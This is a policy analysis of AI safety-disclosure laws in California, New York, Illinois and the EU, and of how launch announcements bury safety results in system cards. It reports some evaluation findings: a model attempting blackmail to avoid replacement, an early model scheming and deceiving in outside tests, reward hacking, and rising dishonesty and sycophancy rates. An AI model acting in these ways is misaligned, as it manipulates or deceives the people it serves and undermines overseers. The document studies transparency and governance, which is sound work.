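# Mandated disclosure of AI safety evaluation results and its effect on how model launches are reported

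## How safety results are reported when an AI model is launched

Laws mandating disclosure of AI safety evaluation results require developers to publish what they found when they tested a model for dangers, or to give those findings to a regulator. California (with SB 53), New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed such laws, partly in the hope that safety results will matter at a model's launch, when the public first hears of it. At present, most of the attention at launch goes to capability scores, which are results on tests of useful abilities such as coding or mathematics.

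A safety evaluation is a test of whether a model can cause serious harm, tends to behave harmfully, or resists misuse. Large developers run many of these before a release and usually publish the results in a separate document, much longer than the one that reports coding scores.

### The launch announcement and the system card

A developer introduces a new model in a launch announcement, a web page or post that combines news and advertising. It covers what the model can do, how it scores against rivals, what it costs and where to get it. Its readers are mostly customers, programmers and reporters. After Anthropic released Claude 4 in May 2025, *AI long-distance runner*, a news story on the German technology site heise, repeated the coding scores and referred readers to Anthropic's blog post for further results.

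Most of the safety results are in the system card (some developers call it a model card), the longer technical document released with the model. The format descends from a 2019 proposal by Margaret Mitchell and colleagues at Google, which predates today's general-purpose models. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) points out that the original template had room for ethical considerations but no dedicated structure for safety evaluations. Developers have therefore had to work out their own structure.

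System cards have a more expert readership. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, consider them valuable partly because they let outsiders scrutinise a developer's methods, which requires readers who can judge, say, a virology test. Commentators such as Willison (2025), a software developer who blogs about AI, also read them. He called Anthropic's cards "always worth a look", and thezvi, in the specialist newsletter *Claude 4 You*, went through the Claude 4 safety material and argued with it. Most other people accept the published figures without checking them, so it matters a good deal what the developer reports, and where. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, note that people choosing a model commonly rely on the results in its documentation instead of running their own tests,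 partly because reading needs no computing power.

### Kinds of safety evaluation

Safety evaluations fall roughly into tests of dangerous capabilities, behavioural tendencies and safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, the two models in the Claude 4 launch, contains examples of each.

Dangerous-capability tests measure whether a model could help someone do serious harm. In one test, Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. A control group had only basic internet resources, while other groups could also use a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. Plans from the control group averaged 25% and those from people using Claude Opus 4 averaged 63%, each give or take 13 points, for an "uplift" of 2.53 times. Under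 Anthropic's threat analysis, an uplift of up to 2.8 keeps the risk acceptable, and 5 or more adds significant risk. Every participant's plan still had critical failures, but Anthropic judged the result too close to the threshold to rule out a need for stricter protections. Of the safety tests, this kind is the most similar to a capability test because both measure ability, but here a higher score means greater risk, and the developer removes the safeguards to measure the model's full ability.

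Tests of behavioural tendency examine what a model does when it has a choice. Anthropic set up Claude Opus 4 as an assistant at a fictional company and gave it emails implying that a new system would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. Even when the emails described the replacement as more capable and as sharing the model's values, the model attempted blackmail in 84% of runs. Such tests don't measure skill or have an answer key, and their results depend heavily on the scenario. Anthropic designed this one so that the model could only blackmail the engineer or accept replacement, and reported that the model otherwise strongly preferred ethical means, such as pleading with decision-makers by email. It is much less clear what the 84% rate implies about behaviour in a real office than what a score on a maths benchmark implies about solving maths problems elsewhere.

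Safeguard tests check whether a model's protections hold when somebody tries to get past them. In a prompt injection attack, for example, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or pop-up, hoping that a model operating a computer will follow them. Across about 600 scenarios, Claude Opus 4 scored 71% at preventing such attacks without extra safeguards and 89% with them. Its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had scored 74% and 88%, so the newer model did slightly worse on its own and about the same with the extra safeguards. Unlike a capability score, which usually describes a model working on a task without an adversary, a safeguard score describes a whole product facing an attacker, and it holds only for the attacks the testers tried.

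Other developers divide safety evaluations into similar categories. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), for example, has sections on abuse potential, concerning propensities, and dual-use capabilities.

### The launch of Claude 4

Anthropic released Claude 4 on 22 May 2025, before any of the disclosure laws applied. The announcement, *Introducing Claude 4* (2025), opens by claiming new standards for "coding, advanced reasoning, and AI agents" and calls Claude Opus 4 the world's best coding model. It then lists new features and prices, followed by scores of 72.5% on SWE-bench, a test built from real software engineering tasks, and 43.2% on Terminal-bench, another coding test. It also includes praise from ten companies that use the models and a bar chart comparing the Claude models with their rivals.

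The announcement has one sentence about safety, near the end, under the heading "Getting started". In it, Anthropic wrote that the models come with "extensive testing and evaluation to minimize risk and maximize safety", including measures for higher AI Safety Levels such as ASL-3, which are part of the company's own graded scale of protections. The sentence gives no results. Elsewhere, the announcement includes one figure relevant to safety. Both models were 65% less likely than Claude Sonnet 3.7 to use shortcuts or loopholes to complete tasks susceptible to them. Researchers call this behaviour reward hacking, and the system card has a whole chapter on it, but the announcement lists the reduction under "Model improvements" and presents it as a product improvement for programmers.

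The announcement also has a careful appendix on method, which states that Anthropic scored its models on all 500 SWE-bench problems while OpenAI's figures cover 477. The appendix gives no comparable detail for any safety test.

The safety results were in the system card, a PDF of about 120 pages, nearly three times as long as the card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Willison linked directly to the PDF because he could not find a web page for it. The prompt-injection scores are on page 20, the blackmail result on page 27 and the bioweapons trial on page 93. Page 31 has a finding that many customers might have wanted to know about, which is that an early version of Claude Opus 4 schemed and deceived at high rates in tests by Apollo Research, an outside firm hired by Anthropic. Apollo advised against deploying that version even inside the company. Anthropic wrote in the card that it believed it had since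 brought the behaviour roughly into line with that of other deployed models, but that it had no results on the same tests for the final model. Anthropic also publishes short summaries of selected safety evaluations on a transparency page, which is separate from the announcement too.

All of this was public on launch day, and reporters found some of it. Fortune (2025) ran a story on the blackmail result two days later, so the business press can pick up a striking finding from page 27 of a PDF even without a disclosure law. Fortune also counted the launch among the better ones because Anthropic had published a full safety report with the models, while Google and OpenAI had drawn criticism for delayed or missing cards. The gap between Anthropic's announcement and its card therefore occurred at a developer that was documenting more than some of its main rivals.

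A second launch from that year shows how readers can miss a result even when it is in the model card. xAI released Grok 4.1 in November 2025, and The Decoder reported that it topped a ranking of emotional intelligence. In the model card, xAI wrote that training the model to be honest lowers the rate at which it lies. But the card's table shows that the dishonesty rate rose from 0.43 for Grok 4 to 0.49 for Grok 4.1 in its reasoning mode. Sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with a user who is wrong, rose from 0.07 to 0.19. The training may still have kept the dishonesty rate lower than it would otherwise have been. xAI did not mention the increases in its text, and they came to light only when a journalist compared the table's columns.

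### How general the pattern is

The best-known count comes from the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field by Stanford University's HAI institute. It covers seven prominent models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5, and records which of nine capability benchmarks and nine "responsible AI" benchmarks their developers report. (A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a fixed scoring method.) According to the Index, developers reported 36 of the 63 possible capability results and five of the 63 possible responsible AI results. Claude Opus 4.5 was the only model with results on more than two of the responsible AI benchmarks.

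That last claim is wrong in at least one case. xAI reports results for Grok 4.1 on three of the nine: WMDP, a test of weapons-related knowledge, the hacking test Cybench, and the persuasion test MakeMeSay. Correcting for this would raise the total to eight cells at most, which is still very few. More importantly, a developer may have run safety tests and still have empty cells. Stanford HAI notes that the leading developers test internally but rarely disclose the results on a common set of benchmarks. The blackmail experiment and the bioweapons trial would not fill any cell in such a grid. The count is strong evidence that developers share no standard set of safety tests, but it is weak evidence of how much testing they do.

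*AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) reviews 100 model cards from the wider population of models on Hugging Face, a website where developers post models for others to download. It sorts the cards' contents into 11 categories and marks each category on each card as detailed, merely mentioned or absent. Over 90% of the cards covered model architecture, evaluation metrics and computing requirements. A caption puts safety-critical categories "often" below 50%, but the figures in the text are higher: about 65% of cards had something on safety evaluation and about 60% on bias and fairness, and only interpretability, at about 20%, was clearly below half. The cards frequently mentioned safety evaluation but rarely described it in detail.

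Repository cards are a poor stand-in for launches by the largest developers, and a second analysis in the same paper offers slight evidence of this. Mamirov and colleagues had three language models grade the public documentation of 50 models by majority vote, with extra weight on safety topics. xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic reached about 80% of the available points, while most providers fell below 60%. The grades measure whether the documentation is complete, not whether it is true, but they suggest that some leading companies publish most of their safety material somewhere, and that where they publish it is a bigger problem than what they leave out.

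Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, repeated the exercise on a larger scale with the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. They found a card for 498 of them and safety-specific fields for 376, or about 75%. This measure is generous because they searched for safety-related keywords, so a stock warning that a model "may generate harmful content" can count. They found that safety sections often contain little more than such warnings and don't describe any tests. They also found that a model's popularity predicts almost nothing about how thoroughly its card covers safety, while the identity of its developer predicts a good deal more.

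None of these studies examined launch announcements. For the pages that the public reads first, the evidence consists of individual cases like Claude 4.

The asymmetry has a fairly plain commercial reason. A coding score helps customers judge what they are buying, while a 2.53-fold uplift in bioweapons planning gives them no reason to buy, and even a reassuring safety figure reminds them of a danger. Reuel and colleagues, who read 186 developers' release reports and interviewed developers about testing for social impacts such as bias and privacy, found that companies give these disclosures low priority unless they help product adoption or compliance requires them. (The study left out weapons-related tests, so it bears on catastrophic risks only by analogy.) The 65% reduction in shortcuts fits this finding, since it was the safety-related number with an obvious use to paying programmers and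 it appeared in the announcement. Public leaderboards also encourage companies to emphasize capabilities because, as Stanford HAI observes, the main ones rank models overwhelmingly on skills such as reasoning, coding and mathematics. Documentation also takes staff time and can reveal trade secrets. Some of the reluctance has a more innocent cause, since fairness means different things in a hiring tool and a medical one and is hard to reduce to a number for a bar chart in either case.

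### The argument for a mandate

If customers reward capability scores and largely ignore safety results, a law might supply the missing incentive. The interviews by Reuel and colleagues give some ground for expecting this, since compliance was one of the few things that moved developers to disclose. But what a disclosure law produces is a document, and Anthropic had already produced one without changing what led its announcement. To get from a required document to a different kind of launch, the argument needs four premises:

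1. The law gets developers to publish safety results that they would otherwise withhold, delay or thin out.
2. The results are comparable, meaning that a reader can infer from two of them which model is safer in the respect tested.
3. Readers notice the results and use them when they choose, report on or regulate a model.
4. The results are reliable enough to deserve that use.

Given all four, a developer with a safer model gains by reporting its safety results next to its coding scores, and a developer with a less safe model has to explain why it left its safety results out.

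Disclosing safety results achieves much less unless the results are comparable, easy to find and accurate. Anthropic published the 63% figure from its bioweapons trial, but the figure came from the company's own experiment and a rubric that Deloitte applied, so readers have no rival's figure to compare it with. A comparable figure on page 93 does little for a customer who reads only the announcement. xAI disclosed in the Grok 4.1 card that its earlier cards had reported refusal rates from a faulty run, which used only the English prompts in a test set that spans six languages. Putting those rates in a prominent, standard table would have shown the wrong numbers to more people. Because these conditions can fail separately, each needs its own test, beginning with what the laws require and what developers have published under them at the launches of 2026.

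## Duties to publish safety results in California, New York and Illinois

California passed the first of the three state laws, and New York and Illinois copied much of its wording. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) on 29 September 2025. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm DLA Piper's guide to the act, *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027, so SB 53 was the only one of the three in force when models launched in 2026.

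### Who SB 53 covers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to frontier developers, meaning anyone who has trained or begun to train a frontier model. It defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. The count includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning after the original training run, so a developer can't stay under the threshold by splitting the work into stages. Only large frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, have to publish anything about safety tests.

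Outsiders can't readily check how much computing a company used. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update these definitions. It must consider, among other things, whether anyone besides the developer could verify which companies and models qualify.

The duty to report on a model begins with deployment, which means making the model available to a third party to use, modify, copy or combine with other software. Giving an outside firm access to the model for testing doesn't count as deployment, and neither does using it inside the company.

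### The framework and the transparency report

A large developer must publish two documents. One is a frontier AI framework, its protocol for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten topics, including the thresholds at which a model's abilities become dangerous, the use of outside testers and the security of unreleased models. The developer must follow the framework, review it every year, and publish and justify any material change within 30 days.

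The other document is the transparency report, which is due before or at the same time as the deployment of a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an old one. Every frontier developer, large or small, must list seven items in it: its website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages the model supports, the kinds of output it produces, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. None of these concerns safety testing. Large developers must add summaries of four more things:

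1. the assessments of catastrophic risk that they carried out under their own framework;
2. the results of those assessments;
3. the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved;
4. other steps they took to meet the framework's requirements for that model.

The scope of the first two summaries depends on what counts as a catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or to a crime such as murder, extortion or theft. The definition excludes information that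 people could find in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model.

The Claude 4 launch came before the act, but it helps show which results these clauses cover. They would clearly have covered Anthropic's bioweapons trial. The trial's control group gave a rough measure of how much the model adds to what people can already find, which is what the exclusion for public information concerns. Extortion is on the list of crimes, but blackmailing one engineer, as the model did in another experiment, falls far short of 50 deaths or $1 billion. Anthropic could therefore have left out the 84% figure for blackmail unless its framework treated that experiment as part of an assessment of loss of control. The duty would probably not have covered the prompt-injection scores or xAI's rates of dishonesty and sycophancy for Grok 4.1.

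The report might also have omitted Apollo Research's warning about an early version of Claude Opus 4. The third summary covers how far outside evaluators were involved, and a developer can describe that without repeating what they concluded. The developer would have to include Apollo's results only if Apollo's tests were part of an assessment under the framework, and even then it could argue that the results described a version it never deployed.

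The deadline is probably the biggest practical change, given the earlier complaints about late and missing model cards. A large developer now breaks the law if it releases a new frontier model and publishes the results weeks later. The deadline is less strict for updates, because developers decide when a model has changed enough to need a new report, though their frameworks must explain how they decide. A company that releases many small updates therefore has some discretion to conclude that none of them needs one.

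### Standardised reporting in the findings and in the duties

In finding (l) of SB 53, the Legislature says that some developers' reporting is not "consistent and sufficient" to protect the public, and that "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" is needed. But section 22757.12(c), which creates the transparency report, does not set a reporting standard. It doesn't specify any tests or metrics, and developers don't have to state how many times they ran a test, which version of the model they used, whether its safeguards were on or how uncertain the result is. The act also doesn't define "summary".

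Two further provisions loosen the duty. Under paragraph (c)(3), a developer can comply by publishing the required information in a larger document, "including a system card or model card". Under paragraph (c)(4), the Legislature encourages but does not require developers to match or exceed industry best practice in these disclosures. The framework must describe how the developer approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". This could eventually lead developers to adopt a common external standard, but the clause only requires them to describe their approach.

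A developer could limit its account of safety testing to one sentence that touches on all four summaries, saying that it assessed its model for biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks under its framework, found that the model crossed no threshold, had one outside firm repeat some of the tests, and added a filter for questions about weapons. On the text of the act, that developer and a rival that publishes 200 pages with every score would both have a good claim to have complied. Reporting is mandatory, but only the list of headings is standardised. It is also hard to call the reporting objective when the developer sets the thresholds, picks the tests, runs most of them and writes the summary. The card that Anthropic published voluntarily in May 2025 already went well beyond this minimum.

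The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a think-tank report on the three state laws, favours starting with mandated transparency because the technology changes too quickly for detailed rules. This is a reasonable argument against naming particular tests in a statute, since a benchmark could well be obsolete by the time the law takes effect. It doesn't explain why the Legislature left out rules on how to describe a test. A requirement to state the model version and the number of attempts would become outdated much more slowly.

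A second defence of the act is that its purpose is to generate evidence about AI risks, so that later policy can be better informed. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe it this way in *Trust but Verify*, a guide to implementing the law from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. On this view, companies hold most of the expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it. According to the guide, California still has to decide how detailed frontier AI frameworks should be. That choice also affects the reporting of test results, because the transparency report only summarises assessments that the framework calls for, and a vague framework therefore leads to a vague report.

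### Whether page 150 is conspicuous

A developer must "clearly and conspicuously publish" its transparency report on its website, but the act does not define the phrase. It is unclear, for example, whether a company would comply by launching a model with a post full of coding scores and a link at the bottom to a 200-page system card that summarizes the catastrophic-risk results on page 150.

Hardly anyone would call a summary on page 150 conspicuous in the everyday sense of the word. California's attorney general could also point out that courts must construe the act liberally to achieve its purposes. According to finding (l), one of those purposes is to give the public timely and accurate information, and a summary does little to achieve that if almost nobody finds it.

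The wording favours the company, though. The developer must "clearly and conspicuously" publish the report on its website, but paragraph (c)(2) requires only that a large developer "include" the four summaries in it, and no clause governs where they go. The system-card provision in paragraph (c)(3) can be read broadly or narrowly. Read broadly, it lets a developer satisfy everything in the paragraph concerned, including the requirement to publish conspicuously, by publishing the information in a system card. Read narrowly, it only frees the developer from producing a separate document, and the developer must still publish the system card clearly and conspicuously.

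The company with the summary on page 150 seems to comply under either reading if visitors to its website can easily find the card, though a court could disagree. Under the narrow reading, a company would not comply if it published the card as a PDF that no page links to. It might also fail to comply if the card scattered the results so widely that readers couldn't tell which passages form the summary, because publication must be clear as well as conspicuous.

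If so, SB 53 requires developers to make results available but not prominent. It has no rule on what a launch announcement must contain or link to, and Anthropic's arrangement for Claude 4 would still be lawful.

### False statements, redactions and penalties

One clause, section 22757.12(e), does apply to launch announcements. It bars frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about the catastrophic risk their models pose or how they manage it. Large developers also may not mislead about whether they have implemented and complied with their framework. A statement is exempt if it "was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". The clause isn't limited to the transparency report, so it also covers blog posts, interviews and advertising.

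The clause protects readers from false reassurance, but it may also discourage developers from mentioning safety results at launch. If a company publishes a bioweapons figure next to its coding scores, the attorney general can challenge that statement, and the company can avoid this risk by leaving the subject out of its post. The good-faith exemption reduces the risk for a careful developer but does not remove it. The clause also covers only catastrophic risk, so it would not have applied to xAI's silence about Grok 4.1's higher dishonesty rate.

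The redaction clause, section 22757.12(f), lets a developer redact parts of a published document where this is "necessary to protect" its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must "describe the character and justification of the redaction" as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. No clause requires an official to check whether a redaction was necessary. A developer may seldom need to redact test results, because it only has to publish a summary and can leave details out without explaining why.

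The penalty clause of California's SB 53 is section 22757.15, reproduced in AGORA's online archive as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). A large developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, if it fails to publish a compliant document, makes a prohibited statement, fails to report a serious incident or fails to follow its own framework. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty. For a company just over the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue, and the share is far smaller for the biggest developers. Smaller frontier developers must also publish a transparency report and avoid false statements, but the clause sets no penalty for them.

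Penalising a company for breaking its own framework makes its promises to test enforceable, which they weren't before, but also gives it a reason to promise less. The penalty can only apply if someone discovers the breach. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the act provides "no systematic way to verify compliance", so enforcement depends on media reports, whistleblowers' tips and the attorney general's suspicions. The group campaigns for stricter rules, but the text of SB 53 supports its objection, since the act requires no audit and gives no agency the power to inspect a developer's test records.

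### Confidential reports on internal use

Developers often use a model internally before releasing it, and they don't have to publish a transparency report for a model that stays inside the company. SB 53 instead requires confidential reports on internal use. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it sets, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. The office must limit access to staff with "a specific need to know", and the summaries are exempt from the California Public Records Act. The Legislature's stated reason is that such information could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident.

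The office also receives reports of critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days of discovery. These incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk, but not deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it. Test results like Apollo's therefore wouldn't reach the state as incidents. From 2027 the office must produce an anonymised annual report on incidents, but it has no duty to publish anything about the internal-use assessments, even in aggregate.

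### From SB 1047 to SB 53

SB 53 succeeded a more ambitious bill, SB 1047, which Senator Scott Wiener carried in 2024. SB 1047 would have set up a regulatory framework to prevent catastrophic harm from the largest models, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. He then convened a group of experts, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, to propose another approach, according to a California State Assembly bill analysis. In June 2025 the group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, with principles "rooted in an ethos of 'trust but verify'". The report strongly emphasized transparency and reporting, according to *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*, by the legislative tracker MultiState.

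Wiener already had a smaller bill, SB 53, under way. On 9 July 2025, in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, he announced amendments that turned it into a disclosure bill based on the group's recommendations. The amended bill omitted SB 1047's liability rules. The Assembly's analysis called the bill "much narrower than its predecessor" and its approach "very light-touch".

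In July an Assembly committee amended the bill to require annual third-party audits of whether developers followed their own safety protocols. The audits would have started only in 2030, to give what a second California State Assembly analysis called "the nascent industry of AI auditors" time to grow. Legislators also removed this requirement in September. The AI policy newsletter Transformer judged in *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* that enforcement had become "more 'trust' than 'verify'".

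Internal-use assessments went from public to confidential at about the same time. Stanford Law School's *AI Life Cycle Core Principles Framework Scoring Analysis* (2025) examined the August draft and lists a subsection on "internal use assessment publication" where the final act has the confidential summaries. Winshell's *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025), an investigation for the San Francisco Public Press, reports that late changes also cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and allowed developers to redact trade secrets. Winshell's earlier article, *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (2025), dates the amendments to 29 August and 5 September and reports that they followed tech industry lobbying.

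These cuts lowered the cost of breaking the law and made its reports harder to check. They don't explain why the law lacks a common standard, because none of the removed provisions would have set a common test or format. Newsom said the bill "does a little, not enough", in remarks quoted by Americans for Responsible Innovation. But in his signing statement he called it a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

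### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, before SB 53 became law. Besides requiring disclosure, that version would have barred the release of models that pose certain risks, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025 after negotiating amendments, which she signed on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a guide by the law firm Wiley. The amendments repealed the original text and replaced it with a close copy of California's. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* notes that the final law has no third-party audit or whistleblower protections and has lower fines than the original proposal.

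The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, has the same thresholds, four summaries and provision for system cards as California's law. It repeats California's finding almost word for word, with "disclosures" in place of "reporting", and it also sets no standard to match. The differences are mostly small. Frameworks must describe "in detail" how the developer handles each topic, and a developer that wants to report on internal use less often than quarterly needs the agreement of the new office that will administer the law. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement with that office, which covers ownership and contact details but not test results.

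### Illinois's law

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. It is the first state law of this kind to require an annual independent audit of compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Its publication duties follow California's, except that section 10(c)(3) also requires large developers to provide the four summaries "in a machine-readable format to facilitate verification of model claims".

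The law firm Wilson Sonsini reads most of the Illinois act as taking effect on 1 January 2027, with the framework and audit duties following a year later. On that reading, Illinois will require large developers to summarise assessments made under their frameworks a year before it requires them to have frameworks. This should matter little in practice, because California already requires a framework from the same companies.

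The table compares the three laws as they apply to large frontier developers.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act, as amended) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results for a deployed model | Public | Public | Public |
| Assessments of internal use | Confidential, to the Office of Emergency Services | Confidential, to an office in the Department of Financial Services | Confidential, to the Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |
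| Summary or full result | Summary | Summary | Summary |
| Format | Free; a system card is enough | Free; a system card is enough, but the office can make further rules | Machine-readable summaries, which may be part of a system card |
| Effective date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |

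Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* is the source for the Illinois penalties. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* confirms that the signed law kept the machine-readable requirement.

Illinois's requirement that the summaries be machine-readable is the only rule on format in any of the three laws. A developer can't avoid it by publishing a system card, because the provision for system cards, section 10(c)(4), covers the contents of the report and the four summaries but not their format. From January 2027, large developers should therefore have to publish their summaries in a form that software can process, which would let researchers and journalists collect them automatically instead of searching through PDFs.

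How much this helps depends on what "machine-readable" means, which the act doesn't define. The act also doesn't set a common list of fields. If one developer's file gives an "uplift" of 2.5 and another's gives a "pass rate" of 40%, a program can put both in a spreadsheet, but nobody can tell from those figures which model is more dangerous. A file that contains only summaries is also of little use for verifying the developer's claims, because it leaves out the underlying test data.

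New York could go further without passing another law. Section 1429 authorises its new office to adopt regulations and to consider "additional reporting or publication requirements" that would further safety and transparency. California's act has no equivalent. The Office of Emergency Services can make regulations only to recognise federal rules on incident reporting, and the Department of Technology can only recommend changes to definitions. The examples in Section 1429 concern incidents, sharing plans and sending frameworks to the office, so a developer might dispute a rule that dictated which tests to run. A rule requiring a standard table for the summaries would be easier to defend, since developers already have to publish those.

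## Duties to report safety results to a regulator in the European Union

Under the European Union's AI Act, developers of the most capable models give their fullest account of safety testing to a regulator, and the public gets a shorter version only under certain conditions. The three state laws instead rely mainly on public summaries and reserve confidential reports for models used only inside a company.

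When a developer reports a safety result to a regulator, officials must keep it confidential, but they can ask for more information, test the model themselves and order changes. Public disclosure instead puts pressure on the developer through how customers, journalists, researchers and rivals respond to the result. Reporting to a regulator could therefore make models safer without changing launch announcements.

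### What developers must document, and for whom

The AI Act, passed in 2024, puts its duties on "providers", the companies that place a model on the EU market. Article 53 covers providers of all general-purpose models. According to the official text on the European Commission's *Article 53* page, a provider owes different things to different audiences:

- Regulators can request technical documentation, which covers the testing process and "the results of its evaluation".
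- Companies that build products on the model, called downstream providers, must receive enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations.
- The public gets a summary of the content that went into training the model.

The only document that Article 53 makes public is about training data, so a provider can comply with the article without publishing any test results. The main regulator is the AI Office, part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) notes that only the AI Office can enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models.

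Annex XI lists the minimum contents of the technical documentation. In the copy on the Future of Life Institute's *Annex XI* page, Section 1 applies to every provider and covers matters such as architecture, training data, computing power and energy use, but doesn't mention safety tests. Section 2 applies only to models with systemic risk and requires "a detailed description of the evaluation strategies, including evaluation results". That description must include the criteria, the metrics and the method for identifying the model's limitations. Providers must also describe any adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave.

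Article 55 also requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", according to the text reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* page. Standardisation is part of the duty here, whereas California's legislature put the word "standardized" in a finding. But neither Article 55 nor Annex XI names a protocol, and the annex lets providers use "other evaluation methodologies" in place of public ones.

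The Commission could tighten these reporting duties. Article 53(5) empowers it to specify measurement methods so that documentation is "comparable and verifiable", although that paragraph is aimed at computing power and energy. Article 53(6), which lets it amend Annex XI as the technology changes, seems a more promising basis for a standard table of safety results, though the table would still go to the regulator.

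### Which models pose systemic risk

The Act uses "systemic risk" to mean large-scale risks specific to the most capable general-purpose models. The term is broader than California's "catastrophic risk" because it covers harm to public health, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and its definition has no minimum number of deaths or dollar amount of damage.

Article 51 of the Act, reproduced in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, presumes that a model qualifies if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. That is a tenth of California's threshold, and the Act has no revenue test. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists.

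The threshold may cover more models than intended. The experts who drafted the EU's code on safety and security wrote in a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page that they had assumed only about 5 to 15 providers would be subject to these duties. They cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass 10^25 operations within a few years, and urged the Commission to update the threshold or make it easier for providers to contest the presumption. The July 2026 text still set the threshold at 10^25.

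These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Models released earlier have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Anthropic launched Claude 4 about ten weeks before the start date, so the 2027 deadline applies to it.

### The Code of Practice

The Act leaves open how a provider should test a model and write up the results. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025, supplies much of that detail. Independent experts drafted it for the Commission, and it has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security.

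The Code is voluntary. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that it is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance with the Act, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Providers can rely on it until the EU publishes a harmonised technical standard. However, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues write in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Safety and Security Chapter* that adherence is not "conclusive evidence of compliance".

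By September 2026, the Commission listed 21 signatories of the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright rules. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Meta has not signed. DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list either.

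A company that doesn't sign the Code must still obey the Act. It must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the European Commission assesses. The Commission's *General FAQ* suggests that such a company do a gap analysis comparing its own measures with those in the Code. The Commission also warns that non-signatories may receive more requests for information and for access to their models. Signatories get more legal certainty, and the regulator concentrates on whether they follow the Code. They can withdraw at any time.

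### What goes into the Model Report

The safety chapter's main document is the Safety and Security Model Report, which signatories must write before placing a model with systemic risk on the market. It must cover at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. Samwald and colleagues set out its contents in Measures 7.1 to 7.5.

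Under Measure 7.1, the report starts by describing the model, including its capabilities and behavioural tendencies and how these differ from those of the developer's other models. This would probably cover a change like Grok 4.1's higher dishonesty rate. The developer must also state how it intends the model to behave and provide the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a user types anything.

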